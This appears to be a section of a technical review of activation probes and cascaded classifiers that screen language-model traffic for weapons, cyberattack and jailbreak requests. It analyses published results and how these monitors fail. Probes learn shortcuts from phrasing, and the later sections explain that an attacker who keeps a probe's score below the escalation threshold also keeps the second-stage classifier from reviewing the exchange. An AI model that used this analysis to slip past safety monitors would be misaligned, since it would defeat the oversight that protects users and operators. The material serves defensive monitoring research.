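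| Attention | 75.1 | 66.5 |
| Rolling attention with a nonlinear layer | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| 16-token window with softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Top-K | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| Top-K with variance penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 |

The gain over Anthropic's loss was much larger on biology. With Llama, Top-K raised log-space AUROC from 65.4 to 78.8 percent, and the penalty raised it to 82.2. Most of the room for improvement was in one in-house set of biology conversations, which included both conversations that broke the rules and ones that did not. All the window methods were already above 86 percent on the other biology test, where the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations.

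Top-K did not remove the problem. The researchers wrote 448 harmless prompts containing alarming words, including one in which a novelist wants a name for a fictional disease and is considering "Neo-Ebola". All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts than on the main tests. Most of the probes also flagged players who wanted advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. No pooling rule can help much there, because the whole conversation is about infecting people.

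In tests by He and colleagues, longer moving averages also worked better. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.7 on already trained probes, and detection got steadily worse as α rose, which shortens the average. At 0.1, the latest ten tokens carry about 65 percent of the weight. The 2025 probe used 0.5, which had done best in Cunningham and colleagues' preliminary experiments, but the probes in those experiments had been trained on averages over the whole prompt.

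### When the whole text matters

Averaging sometimes works better than taking the maximum. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained linear probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. The maximum and a 40-token rolling window came close on only one dataset, which contained medical dialogues, and using only the last token consistently did poorly.

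McKenzie and colleagues explain that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while labels in the medical set, the exception, may depend on particular words. When they trained on few examples, the mean worked best, perhaps because it has no attention weights to learn.

He and colleagues found the same pattern when they reused these collections. On one set of medical records, the mean probe on Llama had a log-space AUROC of 88.5 percent, compared with 79.9 percent for Top-K with the penalty. These texts averaged about 300 tokens, against about 3,000 for the weapons exchanges, so there was much less harmless material to dilute the signal. A company that wants to detect both a dangerous recipe and a pattern of manipulation across a conversation may therefore need probes with different pooling rules.

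### The Gemini comparison

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling on much longer texts in their study of prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They used about 3,200 training prompts, none of them long, to test whether a probe trained cheaply on short prompts would work on long ones.

They tested each classifier on nine collections, which fall into three groups:

- Two collections of ordinary harmless prompts, one short and one long. The long prompts combine a coding question with the contents of whole software repositories, and average more than 900,000 tokens.
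- Two collections of "hard negatives", harmless prompts about security that resemble attacks. One has single requests, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, and the other has conversations with several turns.
- Five collections of attacks. They include short requests, long prompts with a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last repository, and conversations that become malicious gradually. The other two disguise short attacks with known jailbreaks or with stories written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

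To compare classifiers by one number, they combined the nine error rates into a weighted average. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on hard negatives 2. They used the same formula to set each probe's threshold, on separate validation data that contained only short prompts. They trained every probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

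The table gives the main results in percent, from lowest to highest weighted error. It leaves out a few variants and four of the nine collections. All the probes except the two marked as linear contain a small neural network.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
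| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 | 10.64 | 2.21 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 2.38 |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax in use | 1.85 | 8.12 | 1.73 | 22.01 | 3.58 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 11.28 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 2.64 |
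| Attention | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 27.41 | 10.64 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 5.17 | 5.35 |
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 8.63 |

Rolling attention applies attention within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 probe designs and produced one close to MultiMax without being given that design.

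The mean linear probe did acceptably on short attacks but missed almost every long one, as in the toy example. Pooling the same kind of probe's scores with a moving average cut the misses on long attacks from 99.13 to 1.73 percent, but it flagged 13.55 percent of harmless long prompts. It also flagged 75 percent of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, though the reported percentages suggest there were only 61.

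The attention probe failed on long attacks for the same reason as the mean. Kramár and colleagues write that it triggers too often on long prompts, but their table shows that it flagged none of the harmless ones and missed 87.88 percent of the attacks. Training on long prompts fixed the problem, but at the high cost described earlier. Rolling attention nearly matched this result without long training prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the version with a weighted error of 2.64 for further work because results for the 2.50 version varied more between training runs.

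### How far to trust the weighted error

In Kramár and colleagues' table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower errors than the 2.50 version, and only Flash Lite has a higher one, so the table doesn't support their claim that this version "outperforms all LLMs". The margins of error are wide, so it is fair to call the best probes and the two larger language models comparable, as the researchers do elsewhere in the paper.

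The weighted errors also don't match the stated weights. For the mean linear probe, weights of 50, 5 and 2 give 12.3 percent, not 6.18. The published figures fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. Recalculating from the published error rates changes some of the ranking:

| Classifier | Published error | Error with the stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 3.1 |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax in use | 2.50 | 3.6 |
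| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 4.2 |
| Rolling attention | 2.64 | 4.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 8.63 | 8.5 |
| Linear, mean | 6.18 | 12.3 |

Flash still ranks above every probe, but the best probe now ranks above Pro, and the two linear probes swap ranks. These corrections are only rough, because the thresholds might also have been different under the stated weights.

Either way, a classifier scores well on this formula mostly by not flagging ordinary users. With a weight of 2 for misses, a classifier that never flagged anything would have an error of 8.8 percent, about the same as the moving-average probe, which caught 98 percent of long attacks. The formula is therefore better suited to a monitor that blocks users than to a first-pass screen.

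The threshold matters as much as the formula for combining scores. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison but gave missed attacks less weight, which leads to higher thresholds. The moving-average probe then flagged 4.19 percent of harmless long prompts and missed 4.76 percent of long attacks. Rolling attention flagged 0.37 percent and missed 9.96 percent. The mean linear probe missed every long attack.

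### Is the boundary or the pooling to blame?

The best Gemini probes pool token scores differently from the linear ones, and their neural network also allows a curved decision boundary. The weighted error alone can't separate the effects of these two differences, but the individual columns partly can.

Pooling is clearly the cause of the missed long attacks. The attention probe missed 87.88 percent of them despite its neural network, while the moving-average probe missed 1.73 percent with only a straight boundary. On short attacks, where pooling matters less, the linear probes missed 11 to 14 percent and the rolling attention probes missed 8 to 9 percent. The curved boundary may explain some of that gap, which is much smaller than the gap on long attacks.

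It is harder to tell what reduces false alarms. MultiMax includes a neural network and still flagged 7.76 percent of harmless long prompts, so a neural network alone does not prevent them. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and switched to MultiMax only afterwards, the rate was 43.97 percent, which again suggests that a probe should combine scores the same way in training and in use. With rolling windows the rate fell to 1.23 percent, but they did not test a linear probe with rolling windows, so it is unknown how much the neural network contributed.

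Their linear probes were also weaker than they needed to be. On 12 unrelated datasets, these probes had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for probes with many more parameters. If the same settings weakened the linear probes in the cyberattack study, part of a curved boundary's apparent advantage comes from better training.

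He and colleagues' results partly fill the gap, because most of their probes are linear and differ only in pooling and loss. On chemical weapons with Llama, log-space AUROC ranged from 55.7 to 81.7 percent depending on those choices. The one probe with a neural network, a version of Google's rolling attention, scored 70.1, while the linear probe with Anthropic's loss scored 78.9. The linear probe also beat rolling attention on biology with Llama and Qwen3, but with Gemma 2 rolling attention led by 73.2 to 70.5. Top-K, which is also linear, beat both in all of these cases.

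He and colleagues built their own version of Google's probe, so the original might have done better. Their exchanges were about 3,000 tokens long, and Anthropic's tests stopped at 20,000, far short of the million-token prompts in the Gemini study. None of the three teams tried a linear probe trained on windows at that length, though that test would show most directly how much the neural network adds.

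## Does a linear screen still work on data unlike its training data?

Real traffic can differ from training data in length, which caused so much trouble for the Gemini probes, and also in language, topic and phrasing. Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift. Tests of simple classifiers on different kinds of data have given results from very good to useless. These classifiers have a reputation for coping well with new data, but the theory that supports it covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data.

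### Why simple classifiers can generalize well

Labelled examples of real harm are scarce, and a classifier with many weights can fit chance patterns in a small training set. L1 and L2 regularization, described earlier, limit this.

In 2004 Andrew Ng compared how many training examples L1 and L2 regularization need when most features are irrelevant. With L1, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With L2, it can grow in proportion to the number of features, even when a single feature determines the label, because the L2 penalty is the same in every direction of the feature space and so doesn't favor solutions that use only one feature. If a team replaces 20,000 word features with 131,072 SAE features and the number of relevant features stays the same, the L1 requirement rises by about 19 percent and the worst-case L2 requirement rises more than sixfold.

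Ng's result is a reason to use L1 on word counts and SAE features, where a few features may carry most of the signal. L1 doesn't have this advantage on raw activations, because the signal there usually lies along a direction that involves many entries.

Raw activations can benefit from a wide margin instead. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. If the weights are scaled so that the nearest examples score 1 and −1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, so the L2 penalty favours wide margins by keeping the weights small. A classic result about the perceptron, an early linear classifier, shows why a wide margin helps. Suppose every example lies within R of the origin, and some boundary through the origin separates the two classes with a margin of γ. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes while it learns, however many features there are. If R is 10 and γ is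 1, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether the probe has 5,376 inputs or 333,312. A large probe may therefore learn a real distinction from few examples if the classes are far apart, even though Cover's formula implies that it can also fit random labels.

Two studies found that probes need little training data. Sadhu and colleagues' compliance readout came within 1 percent of its best AUROC after training on 20 labelled pairs. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes learned from small datasets about as efficiently as a fine-tuned language model with 1 billion parameters, and more efficiently than one with 8 billion.

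### What regularization cannot prevent

Regularization protects against noise (patterns that appear in a training sample by chance) but not against shortcuts, which are cues that reliably predict the label in the training data but not once the classifier is in use.

Suppose all the harmful training prompts are blunt commands and all the harmless ones are office emails. Let x₁ be 1 if the content is dangerous and −1 if it is not. Let x₂ be 2 for a blunt command and −2 for an email. The values of x₂ are larger because style stands out more clearly in the activations than danger does. The classifier has to score harmful training prompts at 2 and harmless ones at −2, so its weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest L2 penalty is w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.8, while the one with the smallest L1 penalty is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

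| Prompt | Score with L2 | Score with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command (in training) | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless email (in training) | −2 | −2 |
| Dangerous email (new) | −1.2 | −2 |
| Harmless command (new) | 1.2 | 2 |

Both classifiers classify all the training data correctly but get both new prompts wrong. Regularization has made the problem worse because it favours the feature that separates the training examples most widely, which here is style. More prompts from the same two collections would not help.

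### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Some probes have performed well on data very different from their training data. McKenzie and colleagues used about 8,000 synthetic examples to train their probes for detecting high-stakes conversations.

GPT-4o wrote the training examples in pairs, which made a classifier less likely to learn shortcuts. For each pair, it first invented a high-stakes and a low-stakes situation involving the same kind of people in the same field. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another teacher's students are losing interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two similar in tone, length, language and style. A classifier based on word counts was right on 88.9 percent of the training data, using words such as "crisis" and "minor", and the researchers removed the examples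 that relied most on such words.

The six test collections contained conversations with harmful requests, conversations in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and short prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Their average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the synthetic data.

The attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic examples, but averaged 0.916 on the six outside collections. Probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.913 and 0.887. A word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic data did much worse, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

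The researchers also compared the probe with separate language models, which they either prompted to judge each conversation or fine-tuned on the synthetic data. The probe beat all the 1-billion-parameter models and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, but a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the largest prompted models did better than the probe. The size of the gap is unclear because the paper gives two different average AUROCs for the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, 0.929 and 0.970. It also gives two for the prompted Llama 3.1 8B, 0.877 and 0.916, so the probe either beat that model or tied with it.

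At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55 percent. Single words caused some of the probe's errors. It flagged a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. Other errors came from missing context. The probe often missed cases like a request for a stock price, which looks routine but is high-stakes when the model is advising traders in real time.

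Adding just 32 examples from the same source as a test collection improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The synthetic data still helped even when 256 such examples were available.

These results probably overstate how well the probe would do on real traffic, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded conversations it classified as ambiguous. Its labels seem reasonable, though, since human reviewers agreed with them 87 percent of the time and with each other 78 percent of the time.

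### When the source gives away the label

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) got far worse results with harmful prompts in *False Sense of Security*. They trained a linear support vector machine on the last token's activations in each of seven language models. Each training set combined a harmful collection with a harmless one, much like the commands and emails in the example above, and used at most 500 prompts from each.

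The probes were right more than 98 percent of the time on new prompts from the same two collections, but they missed most of the harmful requests in a different collection, HarmBench. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval caught between 10.5 and 30.5 percent of the HarmBench requests, depending on the model, and those trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught between 0 and 7.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of each prompt while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then reworded the rewrites with different sentence patterns, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them as harmless. This suggests that the probes had mostly learned the phrasing of the requests in the harmful collection. The researchers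 did not reword the dangerous prompts this way, so it is unclear how many of them the probes would still have caught.

Alarming words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A small neural network on the same activations made nearly as many mistakes on the harmless rewrites, so the linear boundary was not the main problem.

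The information the probes needed was probably available, because three of the models, when asked whether a prompt was harmful, answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time on every collection tested. But the probes' training data had so little variety that a probe could separate the examples by phrasing alone, without using that information. The high-stakes probes had more training examples, and pairs that matched in style. Kramár and colleagues also conclude from their Gemini study that a better probe design is not enough without diverse training data.

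### Holding out whole datasets

Training data from more sources helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 105,000 prompts from 17 collections. The harmful ones included jailbreaks, direct requests for harmful content, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in an email or other material the model reads.

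Researchers usually test such classifiers by cross-validation. They split the pooled data at random into, say, five parts, then train a classifier on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested. Every test prompt then closely resembles some prompts in the training data. Fomin instead held out one whole collection at a time, training on the others and testing on that one. The table gives the AUROC of L2-regularized linear probes under both methods.

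| Model | Cross-validation | Whole collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages hide large differences between collections. On Llama, the probe caught 90.8 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that collection was left out of training, but only 42.8 percent of those in HarmBench. It also flagged 17.4 percent of ordinary Enron emails when it had trained on none, compared with less than 1 percent when its training data included other Enron emails.

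SAE features did not solve the problem of screening data unlike the training data. On Llama, with whole collections left out of training, a probe on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.838, and a small neural network on raw activations had one of 0.841. On Gemma, however, the SAE probe was 76.2 percent accurate, compared with 68.3 percent for the probe on raw activations.

Part of the explanation is that 11 of the 17 collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognizing the collection was enough to know the label. A linear classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6 percent of the time using SAE features and 89.1 percent of the time using raw activations, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. But accuracy also fell on collections that mixed harmful and harmless prompts. In five of them, it was on average 12.5 points lower when the whole collection was left out of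 training.

To find the shortcuts, Fomin measured how much each SAE feature's weight depended on any one collection. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without collection i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾/wⱼ).

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one collection is missing has a retention of 0.03. A negative value means the weight changed sign. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Eight of these fired at similar rates on harmful and harmless prompts. The other six fired mostly on harmful prompts, so a reviewer who checked only which prompts they fired on would have approved them.

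Removing these 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so they do not explain the gap by themselves. Other features carried much of the same information. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the collections. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on a set of attacks through software tools, and the overall average fell by 1.75 points. The directions that identify a collection seem to overlap with those that indicate danger, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other. None of the seven remedies tested, including giving small collections more weight, raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

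The fall in AUROC may overstate how much worse the probes became at ranking prompts. A different probe scored each left-out collection, and the reported AUROC was calculated from all their scores together. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, this AUROC can fall even if both rank their own prompts well.

Separate guard models also had weaknesses. At the same false positive rate of 3 percent, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4 percent of direct harmful requests and the Llama probe caught 63.9 percent. On hidden instructions, the probe caught 60.4 percent and Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4 percent.

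### What compliance detectors respond to

A detector can also ignore the rule it is supposed to apply. Sadhu and colleagues crossed rules with scenarios and showed that fast detectors fail to compare a case with its rule. In a simpler test on ordinary compliance cases, they changed or deleted the rule and retrained their linear readout each time.

| Text given to the readout | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
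| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another field | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

The readout did just as well without the rule, so it must have been judging whether the scenario sounded like a violation. The sentiment of the writing was also a strong clue, since a readout trained to distinguish positive from negative film reviews had an average AUROC of 0.914 on the same compliance cases. The researchers had decided in advance that their readout should significantly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of 20 areas of regulation, but it did so in 11.

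In a similar test of Latent Policy Guard, deleting the violated clause changed only 44.5 percent of its unsafe verdicts to safe.

A harm screen does not always need a written policy as input, because the policy is built into its training labels. But if a company changes its policy, for example to allow some kinds of security research, the screen will keep applying the old one until someone relabels the data and retrains the screen.

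### New languages, topics and models

A change of language alone may not make probes on raw activations much less accurate. In the high-stakes study, which used synthetic data in English, French, German and Hindi, probes trained on one language were about as accurate on the others, but the same model wrote all of the texts. In Fomin's tests, the Llama probe detected only 55.8 percent of a multilingual collection of jailbreaks that it had not trained on, though these differed from the training prompts in more than language.

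Changes of topic are much harder. Sadhu and colleagues pooled 11 datasets on regulatory compliance, professional advice and harmful content. When they tested their readout on each dataset after training it on the others, its average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the training data included examples from the test dataset. A classifier based on word counts also averaged 0.728, although the readout did far better on the main compliance dataset, scoring 0.783 against 0.523. When the researchers trained the readout only on the compliance and advice datasets and tested it on harmful content, its AUROC fell to 0.552. When they swapped the training and test data, it was 0.476, slightly worse than guessing.

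Fomin saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Llama probe caught 71.1 percent of direct harmful requests when one of the two collections of such requests was left out of its training data, and 44.6 percent when both were. A probe for biological weapons is therefore unlikely to catch fraud unless its training data include examples of fraud.

Retraining a probe for a new underlying model is easy if the labelled text is still available. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their readout with ten pairs of examples on nine models, including several fine-tuned versions of the same model, and AUROC stayed between 0.948 and 0.962. According to a project summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, one reason an old probe can fail on a fine-tuned model is that fine-tuning sometimes changes the activations partly through a simple transformation. The information is still there, but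 the old weights no longer line up with it.

The new probe may still miss different cases from the old one. Trained on the same prompts for both models, Fomin's probe caught 98.9 percent of one collection of attacks through software tools on Llama 3.1 8B and none of them on Qwen3.5 2B. A company that changes its model therefore has to retest the probe as well as retrain it.

### How to test for shortcuts

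The tests below are for natural shifts, and inputs that someone has chosen to defeat a probe are harder than any of those.

The most basic test is to leave whole datasets, and then whole categories of harm, out of the training data and report the probe's result on each one separately, because an average can hide one on which the probe catches nothing.

The results also need comparing with simple baselines. Sadhu and colleagues found that four of seven public compliance benchmarks were unsuitable for testing probes, because word counts alone did nearly as well as the probes or better. On one benchmark, a word-count classifier that was not given the policy had an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers also tested 200 random directions in the activations, choosing the best layer for each as they had for their readout. These directions averaged an AUROC of 0.714 on the main compliance dataset, so a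 probe that scores 0.7 there may have learned nothing.

If a team suspects a particular shortcut, it can build a test set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For the commands and emails, that set would include dangerous and harmless prompts in both styles. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used this kind of test on probes meant to detect whether a language model recognizes that it is being tested. The probes responded mainly to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

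*The Illusion of Intent* applies the same idea to vocabulary, using harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same words but differ in intent. This is a fairer test than deleting suspicious words. Deletion lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, but it can also make a harmful request harmless. In a small pilot, training on the matched pairs made probes substantially more reliable on prompts with shared vocabulary.

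Finally, the test has to keep the threshold fixed, as it would be in use. AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks items, so it can't show whether a threshold still works. Sadhu and colleagues set thresholds for a false positive rate of 5 percent in one area of regulation and applied them in the others. The median false positive rate rose only to 7 percent, but in the worst 5 percent of cases it was at least 26 percent. In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some collections to 0.73 for another. A team can correct the threshold with a few labelled examples from the new setting, if it notices that the setting has changed.

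## What changes when the screen only decides what gets a closer look?

When a screen escalates exchanges instead of blocking them, a rise in its false positive rate from 5 to 26 percent sends about five times as many harmless exchanges to the second stage, but few users would notice. The company's costs and the amount of harm it catches then depend on both stages.

### The cost of a cascade

The formula given earlier for screening prompts, C = c₁ + f·c₂, also applies to whole exchanges. c₁ and c₂ are now the compute needed to run the first and second stages on an exchange, and f is the fraction of exchanges escalated to the second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) describes two real cascades that we can use to check the formula.

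In the first cascade, a language model screened all traffic and escalated about 10 percent to a second model that used about three times as much compute. With the second model's compute, c₂, set to 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.10, or 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, which matches the reported share. In the second cascade, described as production-grade, a linear probe replaced the first model and escalated about 5.5 percent. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055. The first cascade therefore uses 7.9 times as much compute as the second, close to the reported reduction of roughly 8 times.

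The table shows the total cost at other escalation rates, as a multiple of running the second stage on everything.

| Escalated | First stage costs a third of the second | First stage nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 5.5% | 0.39 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 43% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, it can never cut the total cost more than threefold, however little it escalates. A probe's own cost is negligible, so the total is proportional to the escalation rate. For the cost of the first cascade, which used a language model as its first stage, a probe could escalate 43 percent of traffic, over four times as much as the language model did. A probe can therefore be a worse classifier than the language model and still catch more harm for the same money, if the company lowers the threshold for escalation. Anthropic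 kept the saving instead, and its probe escalates less traffic than the language model did.

### What the first stage misses

The system catches a harmful exchange only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage flags it. Overall recall is therefore

R = r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ is the first stage's recall and r₂ is the share of escalated harmful exchanges that the second stage flags. If r₁ is 95 percent and r₂ is 90 percent, the system catches 85.5 percent. A perfect second stage would raise this to 95 percent, and nothing done to the second stage could raise it further.

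False positive rates multiply in the same way. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05 percent for refusal, or about one in 110 escalations.

The second factor in each product applies only to exchanges that the first stage escalated, so testing the second stage alone doesn't measure it directly. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing, states that standalone rates can be used only if the two stages err independently among exchanges with the same true label. If the first stage flags 5 percent of harmless traffic and the second alone would flag 1 percent, the pair flags 0.05 percent when their errors are independent. If the first stage's 5 percent includes everything the second would wrongly flag, the pair flags the full 1 percent, which is 20 times as many false alarms.

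Two stages that make different mistakes remove each other's false alarms, but they miss more harmful outputs than stages whose misses overlap, because both stages must flag an output for it to be caught. If the stages have standalone recalls of 95 and 90 percent and their misses are independent, together they catch 85.5 percent of harmful outputs. If the second stage would have missed everything the first one misses, they catch 90 percent.

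Several studies have measured how many real cases a weak first stage misses. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes software that detects overlays covering web pages. Adding a first-stage image classifier that needs less compute could halve the number of pages sent to the main model, but the system then missed about a third of the real overlays. The paper recommends running the main model on every page except at peak load.

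Unfamiliar attacks can lower the limit much further. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested cascades on website requests, some of which contained attacks. The training data excluded one family of attacks, path traversal, which tries to reach files outside the folders that a website makes public. The first stage sent the 20 percent of traffic it ranked as most suspicious to the next stage.

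| First stage | Path traversal attacks flagged by the whole cascade |
|---|---|
| Classifier based on n-grams | 19% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| Hand-written rules | 97% |
| None (second stage sees everything) | 99% |

The n-gram classifier needed training on these attacks to detect them reliably. It was tested alone and allowed to escalate 5 percent of harmless traffic. It escalated 97.3 percent of the attacks when it had trained on that family, and 2.1 percent when it had not. The hand-written rules needed no training data, but they also missed attacks. On 423 recent exploits, the cascade that started with the rules flagged 73 percent, while the second stage alone flagged 98 percent.

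The word-count classifiers that Majhi and colleagues put in front of a neural network failed in the same way, passing most unfamiliar jailbreaks with high confidence. On familiar prompts, this first stage settled 80 percent of cases at close to the best accuracy they measured. Testing the cascade only on familiar data would therefore have missed the failure.

Live traffic doesn't reveal many misses either. A company could send a random sample of passed exchanges to the second stage to find misses. In the earlier example of ten harmful exchanges a day among a million, a first stage with 95 percent recall misses one every two days. A 1 percent sample would include one of these misses about every 200 days and would increase the probe cascade's compute by about a sixth. Estimates of first-stage recall therefore have to come mainly from recorded or staged attacks. For their first cascade, Cunningham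 and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged "the vast majority" of their recorded attacks. They don't report that share or the production probe's recall at its threshold, so the upper limit on their system's recall is unknown.

An escalation rate as low as 5.5 percent may also be hard to match. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter classifier with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. On a benchmark of prompts and responses, the pair had a recall of 65.0 percent when the large model checked 43 percent of the prompts and 35 percent of the responses. When it checked 62 and 58 percent, recall rose to 70.2 percent. Safety benchmarks contain far more harmful material than live traffic, so a well-chosen threshold would escalate less in practice, but the small classifier evidently had low confidence on much of the benchmark.

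### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues developed the probe cascade in three steps and had people attack the system at each one. They started with a rebuilt version of Anthropic's older design, which had separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. They then replaced both with one exchange classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. It assesses the prompt, then reassesses the exchange after each batch of tokens in the answer. This used 50 percent more compute because a larger model now read the answers. Finally, they built the two cascades, which also judge whole exchanges.

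| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade, language model first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade, linear probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the final system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores the exchange continuously while the model writes. Once the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, both on the scale of s before the sigmoid:

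final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0 (Anthropic has not published the real threshold). If the probe scores an attack at 2 and the classifier scores it at −0.5, the final score is 0.875 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let the attack pass. The same rule can preserve the probe's false alarms. If the probe scores a harmless exchange at 3 and the classifier scores it at −3, the final score is 0.3 and the system still refuses. The classifier would have to score the exchange below about −3.7 to prevent the refusal.

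### Do the probe and the classifier complement each other?

Combining classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two classifiers rank exchanges in the same order of suspicion and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The probe correlated less with the Haiku classifier than a smaller language model classifier did, even though all three learned from the same kind of training data.

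The probe and the Haiku classifier together missed fewer of the roughly 7,000 recorded attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the Haiku classifier combined with the smaller language model, which takes more compute to run.

The comparison is slightly too favourable because the researchers chose each pair's weights to minimize misses on the same attacks they used for the results. The distortion is probably small, since they tuned only one number per pair and had thousands of attacks. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, and the production weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are close to equal. A larger limitation is that they measured the correlation only on attempted attacks. The number of false alarms the second stage removes depends on how the two classifiers' errors overlap on harmless traffic, for which they report no correlation.

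Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations, but it gives no separate test of this. McKenzie and colleagues, who built the probes for high-stakes conversations, warn that linear probes are sensitive to targeted attacks, though many known attacks require access to the model's internals. Fooling the probe matters more in a cascade than in an ensemble that runs on all traffic, because an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the first threshold also prevents the Haiku classifier from contributing its 45 percent.

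### Where the fortyfold saving comes from

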